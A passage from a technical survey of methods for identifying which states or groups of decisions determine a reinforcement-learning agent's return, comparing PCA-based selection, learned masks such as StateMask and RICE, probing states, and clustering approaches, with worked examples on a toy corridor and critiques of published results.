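$$

Here $c$ is the number of variables divided by the number of observations, $\omega$ is the strength of the component relative to the noise, and $R^2$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true component, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 when the estimate is unrelated to the truth. With 10,000 states and 1,000 recorded sets, $c$ is 10, and PCA recovers nothing unless $\omega$ exceeds about 3.2. Reaching an $R^2$ of 0.8 requires an $\omega$ of about 41. If a coarser abstraction leaves only 1,000 states, an $\omega$ of 5 is enough to reach the same $R^2$. These figures are only a rough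 guide because recorded sets do not have uniform noise, but they show why the abstraction may matter more than the details of the weighting.

### What the ranking by return can repair

The method's best safeguard is the final ranking of the groups by return, because a group that exists only through selection or chance will usually have a low return and rank at the bottom.

However, the test can only select from the groups that PCA proposes. In the corridor, every group of two from the "+" suite earns 0, and ranking them cannot recover A and B. The test discards an incomplete group along with the useless ones, even if the group lacks only one state.

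Testing groups separately also misses groups that only work together. The "−" suite yields {A, B} and {C, D}. The agent scores 0 when only one group's states are normal, the same as for a group of states that don't matter, but it gets out when both groups' states are normal. The final curve would show the jump, since it adds groups one after another, but the ranking would have no basis for placing the two groups next to each other.

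Groups found from failures need a test of necessity instead, in which the experimenter mutates only the group and then each member alone. {C, D} passes as a pair. Mutating {A, B} also brings the return to 0, but so does mutating A alone, so the pair is two groups, not one. The extra tests take little compute compared with sampling if the experimenter limits them to the best few groups.

Here too, the winning group's measured return is likely to be too high, because the group was selected partly by chance. If 20 groups are equally good, the best measured return will be too high by almost 1.9 standard errors on average. The experimenter should therefore measure the winning groups again in fresh runs before reporting their returns.

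### Remedies from statistics

The simplest repair for the "+" suite is uncentred PCA, described by Jolliffe and Cadima, which does not subtract the averages and so keeps variables that are always high. In the corridor, its first component has coefficients of 0.62 for A and B, 0.35 for C, 0.27 for D and 0.13 for E and F. The leading group of three is {A, B, C}, from the same successes in which ordinary PCA could not detect the turns at all. The first component now mostly reflects how often successful runs kept each decision, but this is a limited drawback because, at a mutation rate of 0.8, a bystander is normal in only a fifth of the successes even if the agent visits it every time.

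Rotation eases the restriction to orthogonal components. The analyst chooses the first few components, then replaces them with new combinations of them, each with a few large coefficients and many near zero. Jolliffe and Cadima explain that the new components together account for the same total variance as the originals, but that the result can change a lot if the analyst includes one more component in the rotation. Oblique rotations don't require orthogonal components, so they suit overlapping groups.

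Sparse PCA would determine the size of each group from the data. Levin and Chockler simply cut off small coefficients. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues endorse an older objection to this practice, which is that a different subset of variables may represent the data better. Guerra-Urzola's team compared six methods on simulated data with 100 or 500 observations and 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, using 10,800 datasets for each of three kinds of structure.

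*A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* (2023) distinguishes weights, which define how to compute a component from the variables, from loadings, which measure how strongly each variable is associated with the component. Ordinary PCA hides this distinction, but the two can differ in sparse PCA, and the choice among these methods depends on the difference. Loadings are better for finding groups. A method that looks for sparse weights may keep only one of two states that always occur together, because the second adds nothing to the summary, whereas C and D belong in a group because failures need both.

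Guerra-Urzola and colleagues also recommend sparse loadings for exploring data. Of the three loadings methods they tested, sPCA-rSVD, which adds a penalty for nonzero loadings, was best at finding the true zeros. Rotating the components and then cutting off small loadings also worked reasonably well with the common varimax rotation, which weakens the objection to cutting off coefficients.

In those simulations, every method was given the true number of components and the true share of zeros, which someone analysing an agent wouldn't know. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues' two real datasets were a personality questionnaire and measurements of gene activity. Recorded runs of an agent differ from both because most entries are zero and the agent's route links states to each other. The comparison is therefore a reason to try sparse loadings on an agent, but it isn't evidence that they work there.

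Non-negative matrix factorisation suits the problem better in some ways. It approximates each recorded set as a sum of a few patterns with no negative coefficients, so patterns can overlap but cannot cancel. In the corridor's "+" suite, four patterns reproduce every possible success exactly: {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {E} and {F}. Apart from scale, no other four do. In the "−" suite, after reversing the sign of the weights, five patterns reproduce every failure: {A}, {B}, {C, D}, {E} and {F}. Together, the two suites' patterns include all the smallest sufficient and necessary groups, and the tests by return can remove the bystanders, E and F. The method cannot handle the joined matrix as it stands, because that matrix contains both signs. The analyst must also choose the number of patterns, and the usual algorithms may stop at a solution that is not the best. In a game where each recorded set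 contains hundreds of bystanders, the patterns will be much less clean than in the corridor, which has two.

Regression with interaction terms avoids selection by outcome, because it uses all the runs. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be 1 if the corresponding state is mutated and 0 if it is normal. The corridor's return is then

$$
(1-a)(1-b)(1-cd) = 1 - a - b - cd + ab + acd + bcd - abcd .
$$

The terms $-a$ and $-b$ show that each turn is vital on its own. Neither $c$ nor $d$ has a separate term, but their product has a coefficient of −1, so overriding them does harm only when both are overridden. The positive terms correct for runs with more than one sufficient cause of failure, since the agent can lose its reward only once. The formula is much easier to interpret than a component, and it separates partners from alternatives directly, as the interaction indices do.

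The difficulty is the number of terms. With 10,000 abstract states there are about 50 million pairs, far more than the runs could determine, and estimating effects for groups of three or more is infeasible. A practical version would first use PCA or SBFL to pick perhaps 200 states, which leaves 19,900 pairs, and add a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Even then, the effects of rare combinations would be hard to estimate. Screening by single-state scores could also drop states whose effects appear only in combination, so the 200 candidates should come partly from the PCA components.

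## Sets of states learned by optimisation: masks and probing states

Levin and Chockler draw mutated sets at random and look for groups afterwards, so most of their runs test uninteresting sets. Another approach is to train a second neural network to choose the set. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts this network, and the next batch tests better sets. The network takes raw states as input and usually gives similar outputs for similar states, so the experimenter needs no abstraction function.

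### StateMask

Cheng and colleagues call their second network a state mask. At each step it receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 0, the agent follows its policy, and if it is 1, the agent takes a random action other than the one its policy chose. They use the probability of a 0 as the measure of the state's importance. The mask draws a new output at every step, so if the agent visits a state twice in one run, it may follow its policy the first time and take a random action the second.

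The mask should override as many decisions as possible without changing the return. Let $\bar\eta$ be the trained agent's expected discounted return, which Cheng and colleagues estimate from 500 runs, and $\eta(\theta)$ the return of the same agent under a mask with parameters $\theta$. The objective is

$$
\min_\theta\, \lvert \eta(\theta)-\bar\eta \rvert
\quad\text{while masking at least a share } c \text{ of the steps.}
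$$

Without the second condition, a mask that never overrides anything would be a perfect solution.

The absolute value makes training awkward. The obvious procedure raises the masked return when it is below the target and lowers it when it is above, but the return may then swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues use the fact that an update from $\eta_{\text{old}}$ to $\eta_{\text{new}}$ cannot widen the gap if

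$$
\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_{\text{new}} \le 2\bar\eta-\eta_{\text{old}} .
$$

The upper limit is as far above the target as the old return is below it. With a target of 0.9 and an old return of 0.7, any new return from 0.7 to 1.1 is acceptable. The training rule enforces the upper limit through a multiplier $\lambda$, which grows when the return threatens to overshoot:

$$
\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{sgn}(1-\lambda)\,L^{\text{PPO}}_t(\theta) + w\,\Pr\nolimits_\theta(\text{mask at } s_t)\bigr].
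$$

$L^{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for raising an agent's return. The sign in front of it makes training raise the return when $\lambda$ is below 1 and lower it when $\lambda$ is above 1. The weight $w$ rewards masking and replaces the fixed share $c$. Each round of training runs the masked agent, updates $\theta$ and then updates $\lambda$.

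The guarantee that the gap never widens holds for an idealised version of this rule. It also requires the masked agent to start below the target, because the interval is empty if the masked agent already does better than the original. In practice, the gap shrank steadily during training in all ten games that Cheng and colleagues tried, from CartPole to the strategy game StarCraft II. After training, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by 5.17% on average and by at most 14.98%, in the card game DouDizhu.

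These figures mean little without the share of steps masked, because an agent that is never overridden has an error of 0. In five of the ten games, including CartPole and StarCraft II, Cheng and colleagues set $w$ to 0, so nothing in the objective rewarded masking. The share of steps masked then depends on where training starts and when it stops. They varied $w$ in two games and found that a higher value led to more masking but had little effect on their measure of explanation quality.

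The states where a trained mask seldom intervenes form a sufficient group, at least approximately, because keeping the agent's original decisions there preserves the return. The mask outputs probabilities, so the experimenter needs a cut-off to get a definite group and should measure the return again after applying it. The group may also be larger than necessary. Cheng and colleagues point out that states with opposite effects can also cancel. If overriding one decision lowers the return by 0.3 and overriding another raises it by 0.3, a mask that overrides both preserves the return and marks both as unimportant.

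### Testing necessity after training for sufficiency

The main test of StateMask comes from *EDGE*, the earlier method of Guo and colleagues. For each of 500 recorded runs, the experimenters take the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps by importance and find the longest unbroken stretch among them. They replay the run up to that stretch, make the agent act at random until it ends, and then let the agent finish the game. If the stretch has $l$ of the run's $L$ steps and the reward changes by $d$ out of a possible $d_{\max}$, then

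$$
\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}.
$$

StateMask scored highest in all ten games, ahead of EDGE, value-max and LazyMDP. EDGE fits a statistical model to recorded runs. The other two rely on the agent's own value estimates. Value-max ranks states by their estimated value, while LazyMDP uses the gap in estimated value between the best and the average action.

The score measures damage relative to length. Overriding one step out of 100 and losing a tenth of the reward scores 2.3, the same as overriding ten steps and losing all of it. The test also overrides only one unbroken stretch, so it cannot show whether two distant decisions matter together.

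Cheng and colleagues also overrode the top-ranked 10% of steps, wherever they occurred in the run. In the board game Breakthrough, this cut the win rate by 89 percentage points with StateMask's ranking and by 19 with the best alternative. The drops were 85 and 63 points in Pong, 35 and 33 in Connect 4, and 28 with both rankings in a simulated penalty shoot-out. None of the comparison rankings was random, which matters because Pong agents are easy to disrupt. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* reports a separate experiment in which overriding 30 randomly chosen steps of a 200-step Pong game caused a drop of about 55 points.

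Both tests measure necessity, but the mask is trained for sufficiency, and a state such as C in the corridor can belong to a small sufficient group without being necessary. The large drops in Breakthrough and Pong show that StateMask often finds decisions that other decisions can't make up for, but a small drop would not prove that the mask had chosen badly.

### RICE: a simpler objective and restarts from important states

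Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, removed the absolute value from the objective. They assume that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than the policy's own. Masking can then never raise the return, so preserving the return is the same as maximising it, and ordinary PPO can train the mask. To prevent the solution that never masks, they add a small bonus $\alpha$ for each masked step:

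$$
R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,m_t ,
$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the mask overrides the agent at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The supplement to StateMask had already tested nearly the same design, called PPOMask, and found it worse for agents that play badly. With a half-trained Breakthrough agent, PPOMask changed the return by 29% and StateMask by 13%. When the agent's choice is a blunder, a random action does better, so a mask that maximises the return overrides the blunder and marks the state as unimportant. This is a drawback for RICE, which is meant to improve flawed agents. In RICE's eight test applications, however, the simpler mask took 16.8% less time to train than StateMask and had similar fidelity, perhaps because few of those agents made mistakes that were worse than random actions.

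RICE uses the mask to choose where further training should begin. With probability $p$, it runs the current agent, finds the single most important state in the run and restarts the simulator there. Otherwise training starts from the usual initial state. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table compares restarts from the mask's states with restarts from randomly chosen states of the same runs (means and standard deviations of the final reward):

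| Task | Before | Restarts from important states | Restarts from random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 10.3 ± 2.3 | 17.0 ± 1.7 | 11.7 ± 1.8 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.6 ± 0.3 | −20.0 ± 0.3 | −25.9 ± 2.3 |
| Altering malware to evade a detector (% success) | 42.2 ± 6.9 | 57.5 ± 8.7 | 48.6 ± 7.6 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 ± 19 | 3,664 ± 21 | 3,649 ± 39 |

The choice of states clearly helped in driving and network defence. In Hopper the difference is well within the noise.

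Restarting only from important states, as StateMask's own retraining method did, can make an agent overfit. In a separate malware experiment, an agent retrained this way evaded the detector 50.8% of the time when tests also began at those states, but only 36.2% of the time from the normal start. Its evasion rate before retraining was 33.8%. Retraining from a mix of both kinds of start raised the rate to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%. The method needs an agent that already reaches useful states. It gave no advantage over exploration alone in Mountain Car, where the agent had barely left its starting point.

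The malware agent often compressed the same file several times in a row and got a similar reward each time, but the mask gave high importance only to the first compression. From this, Cheng and colleagues discovered that the environment calculated each reward by comparing the file with the original, not with the previous version. After they corrected this and enlarged the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent succeeded 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%.

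RICE needs only a score for each step, and its theory treats the mask as an estimate of the value of the policy's action minus the average value of all actions at that step. McNamee and Chockler measure something similar. A mask trained on whole runs can behave differently, because how much one override hurts performance depends on which other decisions the mask overrides.

### Either C or D, but not both

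The corridor shows what a mask does with alternatives. The following calculations are new. Suppose the mask can set its output separately for each state and an override makes the agent go straight on. The mask must keep A and B, and it can override E and F for free. For C and D it has four options:

| Masked states | What happens | Return | Masked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, F | exit at C | 1 | 2 of 5 |
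| E, F, D | exit at C, D never reached | 1 | 2 of 5 |
| E, F, C | passes C, exit at D | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| E, F, C, D | passes C and D, hits the wall | 0 | 4 of 6 |

Three options preserve the return, so the masking bonus decides between them. Let $c$ and $d$ be the probabilities of masking the agent at C and at D. The agent reaches D only if it misses the turn at C, so under RICE's objective, without discounting, the expected total is

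$$
(1-cd) + \alpha\,(2 + c + cd).
$$

For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this is highest at $c=1$ and $d=0$. The mask overrides C and keeps D because the detour adds one more masked step. It would therefore mark {A, B, D} as important and C as unimportant, although the original agent never sees D.

Discounting can reverse this choice. The exit at D comes one step later, which reduces the discounted reward by 1% if $\gamma$ is 0.99, the value used for StateMask. The detour is then worth taking only if $\alpha$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, or 0.01. RICE's experiments used values of 0.01 and below, so the best mask would keep C, and the identified set would be {A, B, C}. Whether C counts as important depends on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, two training settings that have nothing to do with the agent.

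Training may not reach either optimum. In the formula without discounting, the total changes with $c$ at the rate $\alpha-(1-\alpha)d$. If the mask starts by overriding half of all decisions and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, this rate is about −0.5, so training protects C and, for the same reason, D. As the agent stops missing the turn at C, it stops reaching D, so training then hardly changes the output there. The result may be {A, B, C, D}, which is sufficient but has one state too many.

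None of these outcomes shows that C and D can replace each other. Overriding only C in a fidelity test would not change the reward, so C would look like a mistake. An experimenter could find the alternative by forcing the mask to override C, retraining the mask and checking whether the return is maintained.

Finding necessary groups requires the opposite objective, destroying the return with as few overrides as possible. In the corridor, such a mask would choose A or B, because that takes one override instead of two. {C, D} would appear only if the experimenter prevented the mask from overriding A and B and trained it again. Each new group therefore requires another full training run, whereas PCA can propose many groups from the same sample.

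### Masks for several agents

When several agents act together, a group of decisions may include decisions by more than one agent. A pass in football, for example, needs both a good kick and a teammate in the right place. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, give each agent its own mask and let the agents share the states their masks pick out. The shared list steers exploration away from states that other agents have already examined.

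The method does not find joint groups, because it merges the agents' separate lists, and a merged list does not show that two agents' decisions matter together. To show that, an experimenter would have to override the two agents both together and separately. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so one agent's move cannot affect another's result.

The training objective is also a weak guide to importance. Its main term for the mask is

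$$
\bigl(\mathbb{E}[m_t]-0.5\bigr)^2 ,
$$

where an agent follows its policy if $m_t$ is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. The term fixes only the average output. A mask that outputs exactly 0.5 everywhere satisfies it perfectly and makes the agent act at random all the time. Maliha and Hougen mention a further term for preserving the reward but do not give its exact form. They also train the policies together with the masks, so the result does not explain an agent that already exists.

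Maliha and Hougen report that overriding the steps chosen by MAGIC-MASK cut the reward in Pong by 15.1%, compared with 12.4% for StateMask, and that the lead was similar in three other games. Several of the published numbers look wrong. The average Pong reward of 22.5 exceeds 21, the maximum in a standard game. The Connect 4 rewards listed for the four older methods are identical to figures that StateMask's supplement gives as gains in win rate after retraining. The text also describes MAGIC-MASK's reward drop as the smallest, although it is the largest. Until someone repeats the experiments, these results are not good evidence that sharing masks helps.

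### Masking video frames

The Deep State Identifier, described in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, needs only recorded videos and the return of each run. One network, the predictor $G$, learns to estimate the return $y$ from the frames $s$. Another, the detector, gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1, and the weighted frames go back into the predictor. The detector minimises

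$$
\lambda_s\,\ell\bigl(G(s\circ m),y\bigr) + \lambda_r\,\lVert m\rVert_1 - \lambda_v\,\ell\bigl(G(s\circ(1-m)),y\bigr),
$$

where $m$ is the list of weights, $\circ$ multiplies each frame by its weight and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. The first term asks the selected frames to be enough for a good prediction, the middle term keeps the selection small, and the last asks the remaining frames to predict badly. The objective thus combines sufficiency and necessity, which StateMask's does not.

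However, both conditions apply to the predictor, not the agent. A frame can reveal the outcome without containing a decision that matters. In the corridor, a frame showing the agent stepping through the exit predicts success perfectly, but the agent has no decisions left to make. The detector therefore finds a group of frames that is sufficient and necessary for *prediction*. It gives only a score per step for the agent's decisions, and those scores must be tested separately by overriding the decisions.

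In a MiniGrid task where the agent must fetch a key to open a locked door, the experimenters compared the selected frames with those people had marked as critical. The F1 score, which combines the share of selected frames that are correct with the share of critical frames found, was 80% with all three terms and 69% with the first term alone. The scores also reflected some dependence between steps, although the detector does not list which steps depend on which. Frames just before or after the agent opened an ordinary door averaged 81 out of 100 if it already had the key and 67 if it did not.

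In a Pong override test on the agent whose videos the detector had learned from, disturbing the agent's action in the 30 highest-scoring states cut its win rate by 78 percentage points, compared with 65 for EDGE and about 55 for random states. For agents trained from different random starting points, disturbing the detector's states cut the win rate by only 31 points, compared with 63 for random states. Training the detector on videos of several agents increased the drop for such unseen agents to 85 points. A detector trained on one agent may therefore learn what success looks like for that agent and miss the decisions that matter in the game generally.

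### Probing states

The Deep State Identifier drew on an earlier idea that requires no masking. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, ask how a policy would act in a few fixed situations and predict its return from the answers. They learn these situations, called probing states, together with the network that does the prediction:

$$
\min_{\phi,\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_K}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\pi,r)}\Bigl[\bigl(V_\phi(\pi(\tilde s_1),\dots,\pi(\tilde s_K))-r\bigr)^2\Bigr].
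$$

The data are pairs of a policy $\pi$ and the return $r$ it earned. The probing states $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_K$ start as random numbers, and training adjusts them like any other parameters. They need not come from a real run. One can also try to improve a policy by changing its actions in the probing states in the direction that raises the predicted return.

Faccio and colleagues normally used 200 probing states, but some simulated robots needed far fewer. For Swimmer, a jointed robot that moves through fluid, training reached a return of 314 with five probing states, compared with an average of 349 with 200. For Hopper, it reached 2,790 with five, compared with an average of 2,969 with 200. Walker, a two-legged robot, needed at least 50 to exceed a return of 2,000.

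One experiment tried to copy a good policy from its actions in a few of these states. For Swimmer, the researchers selected three of five learned probing states by hand and recorded the good policy's actions there. They then trained a randomly initialised network to reproduce only those three actions. This network earned a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. For Hopper, a network trained on five states earned 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the original.

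Two of the five Hopper states are physically impossible because some of their values lie outside the simulated robot's range. Even a possible state may never occur. The copied Swimmer policy never came close to one of its three probing states, yet that state's action mattered because it made the network output positive actions whenever the robot was far from the other two probing states. The three examples fix the shape of a smooth function, and the network interpolates to get actions for all other states.

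Unlike a pruned policy that keeps three decisions, the copied network chooses a suitable action at every step. Probing states are sufficient to *specify* a policy, given a particular kind of network and training procedure, but they are neither a sufficient nor a necessary group of decisions in a run. For example, overriding the agent in a probing state it never visits would not change the run.

The Swimmer result also depends on how simple the task is. Faccio and colleagues found a linear policy, in which each action is little more than a weighted sum of the robot's measurements, that scored 345. A few well-chosen examples can determine such a rule. The experiment has no control using three states drawn at random from the good policy's runs, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the learned choice of states.

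Some probing states resemble critical moments. In one Hopper state, the robot soon falls if it does nothing, but a single action from a good policy keeps it upright noticeably longer. To find out whether such a moment matters in practice, an experimenter would have to look for similar states in real runs and override the agent's actions there.

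## Groups formed by similarity, from recorded behaviour or from a model

Finding real states that resemble a probing state requires a measure of similarity. Many methods for explaining agents use such a measure to sort all the agent's states into clusters of similar states, usually to produce a short, readable description of what the agent does. The decisions in a cluster may also affect the return together, depending on the kind of similarity used, but few of these methods test whether they do.

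### Likeness and effect in the corridor

We know the corridor's necessary groups, so we can compare them with its clusters. Suppose the agent sees only which of its four sides are open. A and D then look the same, with the west and north sides open and a wall to the east, and the policy turns north at both. But A is vital by itself, while D matters only if the agent has missed the turn at C.

| What the states share | Resulting sets |
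|---|---|
| Open sides around the agent | {A, D}, {B}, {C}, {E}, {F} |
| Action the policy chooses | {A, C, D, F}, {B, E} |
| Closeness along the policy's route | for example {E, A, F} and {B, C}, with D apart |
| Effect on the return (smallest necessary groups) | {A}, {B}, {C, D} |

An experimenter who overrides states A and D, which look alike, sees the return fall to 0 and may wrongly conclude that D is vital too. Overriding C has no effect. The real partners, C and D, look different, and the policy never goes from one to the other.

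Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, give an example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. A few pixels show whether there is a diver on board. Surfacing with a diver refills the submarine's air, but the agent loses a life if it surfaces without one. Two nearly identical screens can therefore require opposite decisions.

### Maps of a network's internal activity

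Comparing the network's internal activity instead of the screens may separate such cases, because training tends to make the network respond to the pixels that matter. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 states from agents playing Atari games. For each state, they took the 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer and reduced them to 50 numbers with PCA. They then used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map that places similar states close together, coloured it by features such as the ball's position, and picked out clusters by eye.

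In Breakout, three of the clusters contain the states in which the agent digs a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. Once the agent enters these clusters, it stays in them until the tunnel is finished. The ball can then bounce above the bricks, where it scores quickly and the agent can't lose it. Decisions that serve one subgoal are good candidates for a joint effect, but testing for one requires overriding the decisions both together and separately.

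*Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), a companion paper, calls reading such maps by hand tedious and uses clustering algorithms instead. One of them, which Zahavy and colleagues describe in detail, modifies k-means. The standard version assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The modified version also takes into account the states just before and after:

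$$
c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2 ,
$$

where $x_j$ combines the map position and estimated value of the state at step $j$, $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$, and $w$ is the number of steps considered on each side. A single odd step in the middle of a long stretch therefore stays with its neighbours.

Zahavy and colleagues chose among many such clusterings by four criteria. The clusters should be compact, the agent should rarely move between them, its moves between them should be predictable, and a simple model built on them should reproduce the network's value estimates. None of 10,000 random clusterings did better on all four. But these criteria measure how well the clusters describe the recorded play, and a cluster can meet all four even if the agent's decisions in it are no better than the default. *Visualizing Dynamics* does suggest using such maps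 to decide where to let the agent act and where to take over, which would mean overriding the agent cluster by cluster.

The maps can also be unstable. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found that a t-SNE map changed drastically when they halved the number of states or changed the random seed. They instead train a small network alongside the agent to place states on a two-dimensional map, aiming to preserve the similarities between them. The map stays fixed after training. It has eight reference points, and each state joins the cluster of the nearest one. The agent also receives the state's cluster number as an extra input. The method therefore can't be used to explain an existing agent. Agents trained this way had scores close to those from ordinary training.

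Zhang and colleagues used games that generate new scenery for every level, so states with the same meaning can have very different pixels. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill and matched a written description, and whether the skills helped the viewers understand the agent. Average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.5. These ratings are good evidence that people can interpret the clusters, but they don't measure what the decisions contribute to the score. When mapping one game, Zhang and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time, but only to collect more varied states.

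Clusters can help an experimenter choose where to override an agent's actions, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples. In Ninja, the agent must touch a mushroom at the far right of the level. In one run, it paced back and forth on a ledge with no mushroom in sight, and all these states fell into the cluster for approaching the mushroom. They infer that the agent was reacting to the wall on the right. An experimenter could override the agent's actions in these states and measure how much the confusion lowers the score.

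### Clusters along the policy's route

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states by how the policy moves between them. They connect each pair of states by the route the policy is most likely to take. To find it, they give a step from $s$ to $s'$ the length $-\log f(s,s')$, where $f$ is the probability of that step under the policy, so that the shortest route is the likeliest. They then count, for a state $s$ and a cluster $\Phi$,

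$$
C(s,\Phi)=\sum_{s'\in\Phi,\;s'\neq s}\;\sum_{s''\notin\Phi} \mathbf 1\bigl[s \text{ lies on the likeliest route from } s' \text{ to } s''\bigr].
$$

A state with a high count is one through which the agent tends to leave the cluster. The clustering algorithm minimises

$$
\sum_{\Phi}\sum_{s\in\Phi}\bigl[(s-c_\Phi)^2-\eta\,C(s,\Phi)\bigr],
$$

where $s$ stands for the state's coordinates in a space that places well-connected states close together, $c_\Phi$ is the cluster's centre and $\eta$ sets the weight of the route count. Within each cluster, the algorithm then picks a few "strategic states" that have high counts and are far apart from each other.

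In a maze of four rooms, the clusters matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doors. Larger games have too many states to consider them all, so the algorithm considers only those within a few moves of a starting point (eight moves in a small version of Pacman).

The main evidence is a user study in which people saw explanations of two Pacman policies, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost, and had to say which was which. In 32 usable responses, they did better with these clusters than with explanations based on a decision tree, which groups states by action. They marked fewer than 5% of the cluster explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the decision-tree explanations. Luss and colleagues did not override any decisions in this study.

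Strategic states are places the agent passes through, but its decisions there may not matter. Suppose the algorithm puts E, A and F of the corridor in one cluster and B, C and the exit in another. F lies on all six routes from E or A to the other cluster, while A lies on only the three that start at E. The algorithm therefore picks F, a straight stretch where the default is as good as the policy. The same can happen in the maze, where an agent that has entered a doorway only needs to keep walking. The visit-based importance of Brázdil and colleagues has the same weakness.

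### One action for each cluster

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, did change the agent's decisions. Their method groups states by which input features the policy relies on. A network assigns each state $s_i$ a list $u_i$ of probabilities of belonging to each cluster. A second function turns $u_i$ into an attention map $g_i$, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. Because the map depends only on $u_i$, states in the same cluster get nearly the same map. The method then builds a masked state

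$$
\hat s_i = g_i\odot s_i + (1-g_i)\odot s_{\text{base}} ,
$$

in which features with low weight take their values from a baseline, namely the start of the run. Training minimises

$$
\sum_i \lVert \pi(\cdot\mid s_i)-\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s_i)\rVert^2+\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,u_i)+\lambda_2\lVert g_i\rVert_1 .
$$

The first term requires the policy to act the same way on the masked state as on the original. The middle term compares $u_i$ with $p_i$, a sharpened version of $u_i$, which pushes each state firmly into one cluster. The last term keeps the map sparse.

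To test the clusters, Bekkemoen and Langseth gave each one a single fixed action, the one the policy favoured there on average, and let these fixed actions play in place of the policy. They did the same with clusters made from the network's internal activity and from the raw states. The table shows average returns, for which higher is better in every task:

| Task | Clusters | Original policy | ASAP | Internal activity | Raw states |
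|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −114 | −200 |
| CartPole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 201 | 44 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −89 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 310 | 51 |

Five fixed actions kept the pole up for the full 500 steps when ASAP grouped the states, but for only 44 when the states were grouped by raw similarity. So similarity between raw states is a poor guide to whether they need the same decision. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of clusters by inspecting several runs by hand, which may have favoured their own method, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

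This test replaces the whole policy at once. It shows that one action per cluster is enough, but not which clusters contribute to the return or depend on each other. An experimenter would have to override the clusters one at a time and in pairs to find that out.

### Regions that go with failure

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, group a robot's states by the position of its gripper and then bring in the outcome of the run. They divide the space around the robot into small cubes, called voxels. For each voxel they count the failed and successful runs that visited it and those that did not, and turn the four counts into a score with an SBFL formula. A new run gets the score of the most suspicious voxel it visits:

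$$
S(\tau)=\max_{v\,\in\,\text{voxels visited by }\tau} r(v),
$$

where $r(v)$ is the voxel's rank on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tried 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated runs in which a robot arm picked up objects. Four models controlled the arm, each a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They measured each formula by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best formulas reached 0.704. Of the formulas that Pouget and colleagues used, Tarantula reached 0.655 and Zoltar 0.643, while Ochiai did worse than guessing at 0.471.

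The formulas' ranking also depended on cluster size. Tarantula became the best formula for three of the four models when the voxels were two and a half times as wide, but ranked between 10th and 16th when they were half as wide.

Kanwal and colleagues use only recorded runs and override nothing, so their scores measure association. They point out that a suspicious voxel may be where a grasp fails, where the effects of an earlier error show up, or where the robot tries to recover. The objects' starting positions also varied between runs, so a voxel may score high because objects placed nearby are hard to pick up, whatever the robot decides there. Random overrides avoid this kind of confounding.

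On a second task, moving one object near another, the leading formula's AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.572, and for one of the models it fell to 0.511. A simple measure of how jerkily the gripper moved did better, at 0.617. The suspicious regions therefore depend heavily on the task.

The scoring rule also does not account for joint effects. If two regions are harmless separately but visiting both leads to failure, successful runs that visited only one lower each voxel's score, and taking the maximum never combines the two scores. Kanwal and colleagues plan to study two-armed robots and track which voxels the arms occupy at the same time, which could reveal failures in handing over an object.

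### Safety bounds from a model

With a model of the environment, a researcher can work out what a decision could lead to without relying on resemblance. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use such a model to check whether a policy is safe while querying it in as few states as possible. They compute two bounds for every state $s$:

$$
e_{\text{opt}}(s)=\max_{\pi}\Pr(\text{safe from } s), \qquad e_{\text{pes}}(s)=\min_{\pi}\Pr(\text{safe from } s).
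$$

The optimistic bound assumes the best possible action in every state the researchers have not yet tested, and the pessimistic bound assumes the worst. The importance of a state is the largest difference a single action can make to the optimistic bound:

$$
\text{rank}(s)=\max_{a,a'}\bigl(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)-e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\bigr).
$$

The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Compute both bounds for all states.
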